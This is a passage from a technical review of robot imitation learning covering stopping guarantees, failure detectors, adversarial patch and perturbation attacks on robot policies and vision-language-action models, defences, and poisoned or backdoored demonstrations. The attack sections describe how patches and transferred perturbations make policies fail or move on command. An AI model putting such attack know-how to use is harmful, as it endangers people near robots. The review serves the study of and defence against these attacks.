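$$Z = \big(\lceil \log_2 (5/\delta)\rceil \lceil 2/\eta \rceil + 1\big)\log|\Pi| + \log(5/\delta) .$$

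If the candidates share parameters across steps, the horizon affects the bound only through the total cost, as in the bound for unchanged dynamics. With equal amounts of both kinds of data and a suitable $\eta$, both errors shrink roughly like $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, so halving them takes four times the data.

The constants are large. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 107,000 demonstrations to keep the stopping rate to at most a tenth, and about 460,000 state-only recordings to keep the extra cost to at most a tenth of $C$. Cloning without any change in dynamics needed about 1,400 demonstrations for a similar guarantee. These are worst-case figures, and a real task may need far less data.

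If the policies act partly at random, a single disagreement means little. SeqRejectron instead adds up the squared Hellinger distance between the running policy's and a validator's action distributions, $1 - \sum_a \sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}$, and stops when the total passes a threshold $\theta$. If the running policy brakes with probability 0.5 at each step and the validator with probability 0.7, each step adds 0.021, so a threshold of 0.2 stops the car at the tenth step. The guarantee is weaker in this case, since halving the errors can take 32 times as many demonstrations and 16 times as many recordings. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because Goel and colleagues prove that any method that runs one of the candidate policies needs the number of demonstrations to grow at least as fast as $1/\epsilon^3$. They also know of no efficient way to compute the validators exactly when policies are random.

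They tested a simplified version on a simulated lunar lander, with 30 demonstrations in still air, 30 state-only recordings in wind and three validators. As they raised the threshold, handovers to the demonstrator fell steeply to almost zero in still air, but much more slowly in wind. The demonstrator could land in the wind and took over after every stop, so the test doesn't cover what happens when nobody is there to take over.

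### What the guarantee assumes

Someone must already have recorded the demonstrator in the new environment. This is realistic for driving, thanks to dashcams, but not for a gripper whose pads have worn down in a particular kitchen.

The demonstrator must also follow a single policy in both environments, one that depends only on the recorded state. A wet road meets this condition because the water is visible. But if the recorded state omits the wear on the pads, a careful demonstrator will grip harder with worn pads in a state that looks the same. No candidate can match both behaviours, and the validators may all agree on a grip that is too weak.

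Goel and colleagues also cover demonstrators who don't exactly match any candidate. Let $\Delta$ be the chance that the best candidate departs from the demonstrator at least once in a run, in whichever environment makes this more likely. Both errors include a term that grows like $\sqrt{\Delta}$, so departures in 1% of runs contribute on the order of 10%. For a robot arm with continuous movements, however, $\Delta$ is practically 1, so the deterministic guarantee is as uninformative as the one for plain cloning. A developer would have to compare distributions of movements or count small differences as agreement, and this guarantee covers neither approach.

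### A car in the fast lane, a robot holding a pan

Soundness does not measure what happens after the policy stops, so a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway at the first disagreement can satisfy it perfectly. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse *switched regret*, which scores the whole run, with the demonstrator taking over after the stop. This penalises a policy that hands over when it is too late to recover. But the definition requires the demonstrator to take over at the very next step. In a car moving at 30 metres a second, a driver who needs three seconds to look up and take the wheel travels 90 metres before gaining control.

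A robot carrying a pan of hot oil may have nobody to take over. If the handle starts to slip, opening the gripper spills the oil, and freezing lets the pan keep slipping. Putting the pan down is the sensible option, but the robot must control a slipping pan to do it, which may be what the validators disagree about.

Whether to stop therefore depends on the losses from failing and from stopping, as well as the chance of failure. If continuing fails with probability $p$, failure causes a loss of $F$, and stopping causes a loss of $S$, the policy should stop when $pF > S$. Suppose $F$ is 100. For a robot with an empty gripper, $S$ might be 1, so it should stop once the chance of failure exceeds 1%. For the car in the fast lane, $S$ might be 50, so it should keep going unless the chance of failure exceeds 50%, and no single threshold suits both. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026)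 similarly suggests that agents in general may need to estimate the benefit of each possible intervention as well as the overall risk.

Slowing down, moving to the hard shoulder and asking for help have different values of $S$, and for most of them $S$ is lower early on. A car can stay off the motorway in the rain, and a robot can test its grip on the handle before lifting the pan. SeqRejectron reacts only when the validators disagree about the current state, so developers would have to add a check of upcoming states. They would also have to demonstrate and test the fallback separately, in both good and bad conditions.

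### Asking the demonstrator

If the demonstrator is on call, the policy can ask for an action instead of ending the run. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, analyse a learner that does this throughout its life, in a world that never resets. The learner starts with a list of possible demonstrator models, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it does the following:

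1. Rank the models by their current probability, and keep each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it.
3. Draw an action with those probabilities, and ask the demonstrator with whatever probability is left over.

If one plausible model goes left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, the learner goes left with probability 0.6, right with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. If one model always brakes and another never does, the learner always asks.

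The method makes no assumption about the dynamics. The demonstrator may behave differently in new conditions, as long as some model on the list predicts how. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking tends towards zero. They also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the learner, unless the true model is dropped from the list, which has a small chance of happening. This result suits dangerous tasks better than a guarantee about average loss, which would allow a rare disaster if the loss were bounded.

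The bounds are very loose, however. If the true model starts with a probability of 1%, setting $\alpha$ to 0.0001 keeps it on the list for ever with 99% probability. With two actions, the theorem then allows nearly $5 \times 10^{15}$ steps at which the learner is certain to ask. The learner asked far less often in a toy simulation, where it chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agent and had about half a million candidate models. It asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps. Only three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so it asked at about 4% of the steps that needed one, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

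The true demonstrator must be on the list, and the developer has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing the true model's prior probability. The strongest results also assume that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it. This assumption fails in the fast lane, because the car keeps moving while the driver works out an answer.

Some robots already ask for help when choosing a plan. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes KnowNo, a 2023 method that requests help when too many plans remain plausible. General-purpose models are less reliable at this. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested ways of prompting GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 to abstain from tasks they shouldn't attempt. Explicitly allowing the models to abstain and giving them examples worked best, but they still often acted confidently on uncertain or invented grounds.

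### Detecting failure while the robot works

Most detectors built for current robot policies estimate whether the present run will fail, rather than comparing candidate policies or testing whether the dynamics have shifted, as ReGround's monitor does. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to predict failure from a VLA's internal activity, using successful and failed runs on several tasks. The network takes less than a millisecond per prediction. Methods that draw several actions and check whether they agree are slower, and drawing ten makes π0 take about one and a half times as long.

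The detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold that varies over the run. To set the threshold, the researchers record scores on successful runs and choose it so that at most a share $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the asking method) of new successful runs should cross it. This guarantee holds only if the new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and a change in the environment breaks that condition.

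*SAFE* reports how often a failed run gets a higher failure score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%. Averaged over four simulated settings, the version of *SAFE* that did better on new tasks reached 78% on them, compared with 74% for the best alternative. The same version reached 81% on tasks it had trained on. This is useful, but on new tasks it still gives the successful run the higher failure score more than one time in five.

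*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors under clutter, changed lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. Adding runs with similar disturbances to the detector's training and calibration data raised its average F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 on a physical robot running π0. F1 is high only if the detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. Sounding the alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. The averages include results at very strict thresholds, so a well-chosen threshold might do better, and the detector did beat the constant alarm in the other three settings. But the method needs developers to anticipate the disturbances, and the study didn't isolate changes in dynamics.

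False-alarm rates vary widely. In one setting, the detector in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. On a physical robot running π0.5, its false-alarm rate was 13%, and it had an 84% chance of ranking a failure above a success (interval 64% to 100%). It had at most 14 failures per task to learn from, and operators had stopped failing runs early, so the recordings included only about two seconds of each failure. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) reports between 0 and 13 false alarms in 20 normal runs, depending on the detector and task. Even zero false alarms in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 14%.

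A high detection rate may also include alarms that come too late. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a warning at any point in a failed run as a detection, even if the robot has already dropped the mug. The paper reports detection time separately, but it scores the detectors on recorded runs, which can't show whether stopping would have helped. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. In closely matched conditions, a simulated exploring robot covered 7.7 square metres more after a person intervened than after it carried on alone.

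*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends reporting how often a robot asks for help alongside how often it succeeds, since needless requests burden people. A household robot that did 50 tasks a day and succeeded at 95% of them would fail two or three times a day. A false-alarm rate of 3% would add one or two needless interruptions a day, and a rate of 13% would add about six. If the policy improved to 99% success, it would fail only once every two days, but at 13% the owner would still get about six false alarms a day and have good reason to switch the detector off.

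## Inputs chosen to make the policy fail

The success rates and false-alarm rates reported so far are averages over situations that nobody chose for their difficulty, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that make the policy fail. Suppose a policy copes with 999 of every 1,000 small alterations to its camera image. It scores 99.9% in a test with random alterations, but an attacker who can find the one that causes failure and use it every time reduces that score to 0%.

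### Average and worst-case robustness

Let $\delta_t$ be the alteration to the observation $o_t$ at step $t$, so that the policy acts on $o_t + \delta_t$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, written $\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The two kinds of robustness are then

$$J_{\text{average}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \text{noise}}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t + \delta_t).$$

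Adversarial robustness is the second. The reward still depends on the true state $s_t$, because altering the image does not move the mug.

Worst-case changes to an image can have a much larger effect than random ones because an image contains so many numbers. A small colour image of 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168 values. If the policy's sideways movement were a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size, most of the effects of random changes between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ would cancel. But if every value changed by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction pushes the gripper left, the effects would add up to about 250 times the typical random effect. If random noise typically shifted the gripper by 0.1 mm, the worst case within the same limits would shift it by about 2.5 cm. A neural network isn't a weighted sum, but it often behaves roughly like one over small changes.

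### Where the attacker intervenes, and what they know

A sensor attack alters only what the policy receives, so the correct action stays the same. An attacker can do this without breaking into the robot's software. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that shine patterns of light into the camera.

A physical attack changes the state, for example when somebody slides the mug along the counter just before the gripper closes. The correct action then changes too, and a policy that ignored the interference would miss the mug. The bound here limits how far the attacker may move things. Some attacks, such as smashing the mug, make the task impossible, so a fair test compares the policy with what the demonstrator could achieve after the same interference.

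Most recent studies use printed patches, which are objects in the scene but work like sensor attacks unless they cover something the robot needs to see. Attackers can also tamper with commands before they reach the motors, which is in effect a deliberate change to the dynamics. The same survey describes a method that adds small errors to a chunk of actions so that the errors accumulate. A drift monitor like ReGround's ignores lasting errors below a set margin, so an attacker who knew the margin could try to stay under it.

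Studies also classify attackers by what they know:

- A *white-box* attacker has the trained policy's weights.
- A *grey-box* attacker knows the learning method and the network's design, but not the weights.
- A *black-box* attacker lacks the weights, prepares the attack on a different policy, and relies on it carrying over.

*Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024), an early test of VLAs, found that patches did more damage the more the attacker knew.

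### One fixed perturbation and five cloning methods

The most direct evidence on behaviour cloning comes from Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* They attacked policies trained on Robomimic's proficient demonstrations by adding the same precomputed perturbation to every image from a given camera. The perturbation changed each pixel value by at most 16/256, about 6% of the range from black to white.

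Besides plain cloning and a diffusion policy, the study tested three other methods. LSTM-GMM has a memory and outputs a mixture distribution, implicit cloning scores many candidate actions and takes the best, and VQ-BeT chooses from a learned vocabulary of action chunks. Here are their success rates without and with a white-box attack, over 150 runs each.

| Method | Lift a cube | Move a can | Fit a square nut |
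|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.97 → 0.07 | 0.76 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.95 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.00 |
| Implicit cloning | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.01 |
| VQ-BeT | 1.00 → 0.41 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.59 → 0.02 |

Every method that could do the can and nut tasks lost almost all of that ability. Lifting a cube leaves more room for error, and on that task the results for Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT varied widely across the three random seeds, with standard deviations of about 0.35.

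Implicit cloning held up best on the cube task, which Kalra and colleagues attribute to its random sampling of candidate actions. This may be right, but Diffusion Policy also acts partly at random and failed completely on the can task. The only evidence that implicit cloning is robust comes from this one easy cube task, because it hardly worked on the other two tasks even without an attack.

Kalra and colleagues also tried random noise within the same limit and perturbations prepared on other policies. These are the results for Diffusion Policy.

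| What the attacker has | Lift a cube | Move a can | Fit a square nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| A policy trained with another method | 0.99–1.00 | 0.31–0.88 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Another Diffusion Policy | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| The policy itself | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A developer who tested this policy only with noise would have found no problems, so passing a noise test is no evidence of adversarial robustness. Keeping the weights secret helped on the cube task, but on the can task it did not protect against an attacker who had trained a policy of the same kind.

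Perturbations prepared on Diffusion Policy also worked well against other methods. On the can task, they cut the success rate to 0.01 for plain cloning and 0.11 for LSTM-GMM, compared with 0.72 and 0.83 under random noise. Perturbations prepared on the other methods worked less well against Diffusion Policy. All five methods use the same type of image network, which might explain why attacks transfer at all, but not why they transfer better in one direction. Kalra and colleagues do not identify the cause.

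They report that black-box attacks reduced success on the cube by up to 88%. That figure is for LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.11. Random noise alone lowered it to 0.41, so a large part of the drop did not depend on choosing the perturbation. The black-box attacks also used Robomimic's demonstrations of the same task, whereas a real attacker may have no recordings of the victim's environment.

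The earlier *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) halved the limit to 3% of the range, and a fixed perturbation still lowered one Diffusion Policy's success rate on the can from 0.92 to 0.10. When the attacker computed a new perturbation for every image, success on the cube fell from 1.00 to as little as 0.02, whereas a fixed perturbation had left it at 0.80 or higher. Each computation took more than a second, which is too slow for attacking a moving arm, though a simulator can pause that long between steps.

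Chen and colleagues also placed a patch covering about 5% of the picture on the simulated table. Its effect depended on both the network design and the task. On the can task, success fell from 0.98 to 0.16 for one design and from 0.92 to 0.44 for another. On a tool-hanging task, the patch cut the second design's success from 0.86 to 0.02, but a patch of random colours alone cut it to 0.12, so most of the damage came from having any unfamiliar object on the table.

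### Vision-language-action models

VLAs start from networks trained on a huge variety of images, which might make them less vulnerable to patches. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, using patches that also covered about 5% of the image. The attacker needed access to the model's image and text encoders but not the rest of the network. The table shows success rates averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

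| Model | No patch | Random patch | Chosen patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75% | 53% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 86% | 35% |
| π0 | 85% | 81% | 54% |

OpenVLA, released in 2024, uses one camera. The other two models also use a wrist camera, and π0 had wrist images from the start of its training. Xu and colleagues think that the extra view helps, and that OpenVLA's encoder overfitted to the robot arm that appears in nearly every training image. The patches for OpenVLA looked faintly like robot arms, which is consistent with overfitting. But the three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cameras.

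The attack in this test was also stronger than a real one could easily be, because each camera had its own patch. A single object on the counter looks different from the wrist and from above, and is often visible to only one camera. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), a specially textured object lowered success by 14–19% when it was in view of one camera and by 31–40% when it was in view of three. It did more harm in view of a wrist camera than in view of the overhead camera.

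Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, tested whether a patch works on tasks the attacker never saw. They made patches with seven published methods on one group of LIBERO tasks and tried them on all four groups. OpenVLA succeeded in at most 10% of runs in every group, whichever method was used. Only three of the methods suit π0. Its average success fell from 92% to 21% with the most damaging patch, but only to 82% with Xu and colleagues' patch. A picture of a second robot arm in the camera image lowered π0's average success to 45%.

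OpenVLA is the standard target because its weights are public and it is easy to attack, and several papers report failure rates of 100% on it. Results for OpenVLA therefore shouldn't be taken as results for VLAs in general. These studies also all find that patches not chosen to cause failures still cause them. In *VLAGuard* (2026), a random patch raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 23% to 50%. A study that compares a chosen patch only with a clean scene will therefore overstate how much of the failure rate is due to the choice of patch.

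### Tests on physical robots

Printed patches have made policies fail on real robot arms. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a patch standing in the workspace reduced success from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. The baseline scene had no patch, so an ordinary picture in the same place might have caused part of the drop, though probably not most of it.

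Wang and colleagues tested OpenVLA on a small WidowX arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an adversarial patch in view and in 5 of 20 with one. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used a printed patch to make a Franka arm perform a movement the attacker had chosen. When the researchers put the patch in front of the camera, the arm moved to the target position and stayed there. It resumed its task when they took the patch away, and stopped again when they put it back. This is better evidence than a failure rate that the patch's design caused the behaviour, because a merely unfamiliar picture would be unlikely to produce the chosen movement twice.

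### How realistic the threat models are

The white-box assumption can be realistic for robots because developers often fine-tune a public VLA on their own data, and an attacker can download the same starting model. Wang and colleagues built their threat model on this scenario. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, even black-box patches made OpenVLA fail in at least about 80% of runs, compared with 24% without a patch and 40% with an unoptimised patch.

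The other common assumption, that an attacker can change every pixel slightly, is harder to justify. Such an attack requires control of the video feed, and anyone with that control can usually replace or freeze the whole picture. Keeping the changes too small to see is useful only if a person is watching the feed. These attacks are better treated as measurements of how sensitive a policy is to small changes in its input than as forecasts of what criminals will do.

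Patches and light require much less access, but they have to work under physical conditions. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey in which 29 of 58 recorded attacks targeted the robot's sensors, notes that these attacks can be spoiled by changes in viewing angle, distance or light, by obstructions, by the robot's own motion, and by the camera's automatic exposure. It recommends reporting whether an attack carries over to other robots and lasts through a long task, which few of the tests above do. A patch that covers a twentieth of the picture is plainly visible, and a household would probably remove it if anyone knew what it did, but it could stay up for months in a warehouse full of labels.

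### Training against the attacker

If the demonstrator is on call, developers can prepare a policy for attacks in much the same way as DAgger prepares it for its own mistakes:

1. Run the current policy while a simulated adversary alters its observations within the allowed bound.
2. Record the altered observations together with the true states that the robot reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator, who sees the true states, for the right action in each.
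4. Retrain the policy to give those actions, update the adversary, and repeat.

Developers could prepare a policy for sensor attacks without new demonstrations by altering the images in existing recordings, because the recorded actions are still right. But a successful attack also drives the arm into positions that no recording covers, where only the demonstrator can supply the right action. A physical attack may make the recorded action wrong. If the adversary has moved the mug, training on the old label teaches the robot to reach for where the mug used to be.

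As the full mug example showed, a policy that ignores small alterations can perform worse on normal inputs. How much worse depends on how similar the images are. Suppose the images of a full and an empty mug differ by no more than $2\epsilon$ in any pixel value. An attacker can turn both into the same image halfway between them, so the policy must lift both mugs at the same speed. If the right speeds are 8 and 20 cm a second, the policy is off by at least 6 cm a second for one of the mugs. If the images differ by no more than $\epsilon$, the attacker can turn one into the other. A policy that ignores this alteration must lift both mugs at the same speed even when nobody is attacking, so it mishandles one of them.

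Xu and colleagues avoid the need for a demonstrator by retraining only the image encoder $E$. With $E_0$ as the original encoder, $v$ a clean image and $v'$ the same image with a patch, they minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\|E(v) - E_0(v)\|^2 + \tfrac12\,\|E(v') - E_0(v)\|^2 .$$

The first term preserves the encoder's output on clean images, and the second makes its output on patched images match its output on the clean ones. The rest of the VLA is unchanged.

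This retraining raised OpenVLA's average success under their own patch from 0% to 34%. Under two types of patch not used in the training, success rose from 3% to 22% and to 39%. Without an attack, average success fell by 1.5 percentage points, with a loss of 5 points on the tasks that vary the objects and a gain of 4 on those that vary the goal. The retrained model did almost as well with random patches as in clean scenes, but it still failed in most runs against patches chosen to make it fail, including over 85% of runs on the long tasks.

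### Bounding the policy's sensitivity

Training against particular attacks gives no guarantee about others. A developer can instead limit how fast the policy's output may change with its input. If the policy satisfies

$$\|\pi(o) - \pi(o')\| \le L\,\|o - o'\|_\infty$$

for all pairs of images, then no sensor attack of size $\epsilon$ can shift an action by more than $L\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 16/256$ and a tolerance of 1 cm, $L$ has to be at most 16 cm per unit of pixel value.

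An attack's effect over a whole run depends on the dynamics. If the robot's feedback halves the remaining error at each step, an attack that adds up to 1 cm per step can never push the arm more than 2 cm off course. Without that correction, the same attack can push it a metre off course in 100 steps. The bound on single actions is therefore useful mainly where the robot recovers well from small mistakes.

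The drawback is that the limit also applies to real differences. If coffee near the rim darkens some pixels by 0.05, a policy with $L = 16$ can change its movement by at most 0.8 cm. That might be enough to adjust the grip slightly, but not to choose a different route.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee without changing the network. The robot makes many copies of each image, adds fresh noise to every copy, runs the policy on all of them, and takes the action that wins most often. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the size of alteration that provably can't change the winner:

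$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are cautious estimates of how often the most common and second most common outputs occur under that noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the radius is 0.128.

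That number limits the total change over the whole image, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, so it allows much less change than it seems to. Kalra and colleagues let each of 21,168 values change by up to 16/256, which allows a total of up to 9.1, about 70 times as much. Even if the policy chose the same action in 99.9% of the noisy copies, guaranteeing that action against such an attack would take noise with a standard deviation of nearly 3. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so no policy could find a mug in an image that noisy.

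Even smaller amounts of noise can make a policy succeed less often. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), noise of strength 0.1 lowered the success rate to about 65% for every policy tested, even without an attack. The researchers therefore deployed the policy without smoothing, and the certificate doesn't apply to that version. Those policies guide many agents through a shared space and didn't learn from demonstrations, so the figure may not hold for robot arms. Smoothing is also slow, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls its main weakness. This is a safety problem for robots, because late commands can make them fail.

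Continuous actions are another difficulty, because a vote can't pick a winner among them. The natural substitute is to average the actions, but this can again cause a collision with the box in the corridor. *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (2024) considers smoothing a controller before imitating it, and warns that the smoothed version may lose the original's stability.

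### Masking, and checking the camera against the joints

A patch affects only part of the image, so some defences cover parts of the image. If there are enough masks that at least one always hides the whole patch, then at least one of the policy's outputs is free of the attack. The defence must then identify which one. *CertVLA* (2026) applies this to VLAs with pairs of masks. When it certifies a decision, the chosen movements provably lie within a set distance of what the policy would have done with the attack erased. This suits robot arms better than requiring exactly the same action. The guarantee holds only for patches and textures up to the assumed size. The method also requires running the VLA several times per decision, which Wang and colleagues criticise as a substantial overhead.

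Wang and colleagues' own defence relies on a sensor that the patch can't reach. A robot's joint sensors report where its arm is, whatever the camera shows. The defence works as follows:

1. From the joint readings, the robot's shape and the camera's position, calculate which parts of the image the arm should occupy.
2. Use the VLA's own visual features to estimate where the arm appears to be, as a weight $w_k$ for each small region $k$ of the image. The weights add up to 1.
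3. Compute the discrepancy $D = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k d_k^2}$, where $d_k$ is the distance from region $k$ to the nearest place where the arm should be.
4. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, hide the regions outside the arm that contribute most to it, until $D$ falls below the threshold or a limit on hidden regions is reached.

If 80% of the weight is on the real arm and 20% on a patch ten regions away, $D$ is about 4.5. Without the patch it would be close to zero.

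The method needs no examples of attacks and no retraining. On OpenVLA, it raised average success under the various attacks from near zero to 60–65%, compared with 68% in clean scenes. On π0, average success was 83–92% under attack and 92% in clean scenes. The defence lowered average success in clean scenes by too little to measure with 100 runs per group of tasks. On the real arm with the toy duck, it detected the patch in all 20 trials, and the robot succeeded in 16 of them, compared with 5 without the defence. Detection also remained reliable when the lighting or background changed. Detectors that use only the image did poorly on the picture of a second robot arm, some no better than chance, because the picture looks natural.

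A defence often fails once the attacker knows about it, so Wang and colleagues also designed patches to evade their own. The patches that escaped detection did little more harm than random noise. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only variants of one attack on one group of tasks.

The defence checks whether the VLA's features place the robot correctly but doesn't check the mug or the rack, so it would miss a patch that made the rack appear further left without disturbing the image of the arm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for attacks aimed at particular objects. Such attacks may be harder to reuse, because the attacker has to know the task. The defence also needs an accurately calibrated camera, and knocking the camera out of position would probably trigger the same alarm as a patch.

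### Corrupted demonstrations

All these defences assume honest training data, but someone who contributes demonstrations can attack the policy through that data. Dasgupta (2023), in *Divide and Repair*, considers an attacker who alters only a few crucial moments of otherwise good runs, so that discarding whole runs would waste useful data. His method cuts each demonstration into parts and compares the path, states and actions in each part with those in a small set of trusted demonstrations. It keeps the parts that a classifier accepts, and also rejected parts that earn nearly as much reward as the trusted ones, since an unfamiliar run may just be a new way of doing the task. It then trains a separate policy for each part and links them together. Dasgupta tested the method on a simulated lunar lander, where a reward is available. Ordinary demonstrations have no reward attached, and without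 one a minority's honest preference can look just like sabotage. Testing the finished policy may not reveal the damage either, because a policy with a backdoor works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLAs, includes backdoors of this kind.

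## How much robustness of each kind reliable use requires

Developers have limited time and data, so they can't make a policy robust to everything. Recent tests of VLAs suggest that robustness to one kind of change mostly doesn't bring robustness to the others, so developers probably can't just work on whichever kind is easiest. The tests also suggest that some policies look robust for the wrong reason.

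### One kind of robustness rarely brings another

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested VLAs under 17 disturbances to the camera images, the instruction, the surroundings or the robot's commands. One was π0 with BYOVLA, an add-on that finds the parts of an image that distract the policy and paints over them. The add-on improved success by 22.3% when the image had dead pixels and by 7.3% under image noise, but by only 4.0% on average across all the visual disturbances. The gain for the other kinds was 0.0%, unsurprisingly, because Guo and colleagues applied the add-on only to the visual disturbances. Editing the image couldn't have corrected the robot's commands anyway, because those go wrong after the policy has issued them.

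*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs on 40 LIBERO tasks, adding one of 22 disturbances at a time, each at three strengths. Across the seven policies, success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without disturbances and from 40% to 63% when averaged over the disturbances. The table shows how much of their undisturbed success rate the policies kept under five of the disturbances.

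| Disturbance | Average share kept | Range over the seven policies |
|---|---|---|
| Something covers 10–40% of the image | 33% | 23–44% |
| Noisy readings of the gripper's position | 39% | 29–51% |
| Motion blur | 46% | 2–69% |
| Commands one to five steps late | 48% | 42–59% |
| Distracting clauses in the instruction | 49% | 0–72% |

Changes to the objects' mass and friction did less harm, and the policies kept 70% of their normal success on average.

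A policy that copes well with one disturbance may cope badly with another. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two-thirds of its success under other changes to the instruction, but only 0.4% when the instruction contained distracting clauses. π0.5, which had the highest success under disturbance overall, kept 77% in altered lighting and 34% under motion blur, although both affect images from the same camera.

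The two studies differ on which kind of disturbance does the most harm. Guo and colleagues call the robot's commands the most fragile part. Noise of 2.5% of the largest allowed value cut π0's success to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made it fail completely. In LIBERO-MOR, policies kept 61% of their success when the commands were disturbed, compared with 55% for the images, 56% for the instruction and 54% for the joint readings. But such rankings depend on the disturbance strengths the researchers chose, because there is no natural way to equate an error of a few millimetres in a movement with a stain on the lens.

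LIBERO-MOR's averages may also exaggerate how fragile the policies are. Policies kept at most 78% of their normal success on average under each of its 22 disturbances, and one policy kept about 68% whether the blur was mild, medium or strong. In the pilot test of *RoboAda*, a policy handled objects 20 times heavier without any loss of success, whereas LIBERO-MOR at most doubled their mass. Some of the drop in LIBERO-MOR may therefore come from a difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs other than the disturbance itself. Comparisons between disturbances are probably more reliable than the overall drop.

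Training on several kinds of disturbance can make a policy robust to all of them. Guo and colleagues' method adds worst-case errors to the demonstrated actions and trains the policy to act the same way when a disturbance leaves the task unchanged. It concentrates on whichever disturbance currently does the most harm. The method raised π0's average success rate over the 17 disturbances by 12.6 percentage points.

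### A stable score can come from an unused input

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten VLAs under seven kinds of change to LIBERO's tasks. Moving the camera reduced π0's success rate from 94.2% to 15.8%, and starting the arm in a different pose reduced it to 6.6%. Rewording the instruction did much less harm, lowering the ten models' success rates by 25 percentage points on average. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 81.5% of runs with reworded instructions, compared with 97.1% without any changes.

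To find out why, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks that vary the objects, and its success rate fell substantially only on the long tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the policies tended to keep fetching the original object.

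These policies seemed robust to new wording because they made little use of the words, which is also why they fail when preferences change. An owner who only rephrased requests would not notice the problem until they wanted the tomato sauce and got soup.

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in one of two policies. They trained ACT, a small policy with no pretraining, and π0.5 on 100 demonstrations for each of 28 simulated tasks. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered ACT's success rate by less than one percentage point, but lowered π0.5's by 19 points on one-armed tasks and 24 on two-armed ones. On the two-armed tasks, π0.5's success rate fell by 64% from its normal level with a paraphrase, 72% with no instruction, 88% with an instruction for another task, and 91% with random words.

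By the definitions used earlier, the drop in score when an instruction is paraphrased is a fault, but the drop when it is replaced with another task's instruction may not be. The test still scored the original task, so a policy that carried out the new instruction perfectly would have scored zero. ACT apparently kept its score by ignoring the instruction. A test of invariance therefore needs to be paired with one in which the correct action changes, because otherwise it rewards policies that ignore instructions.

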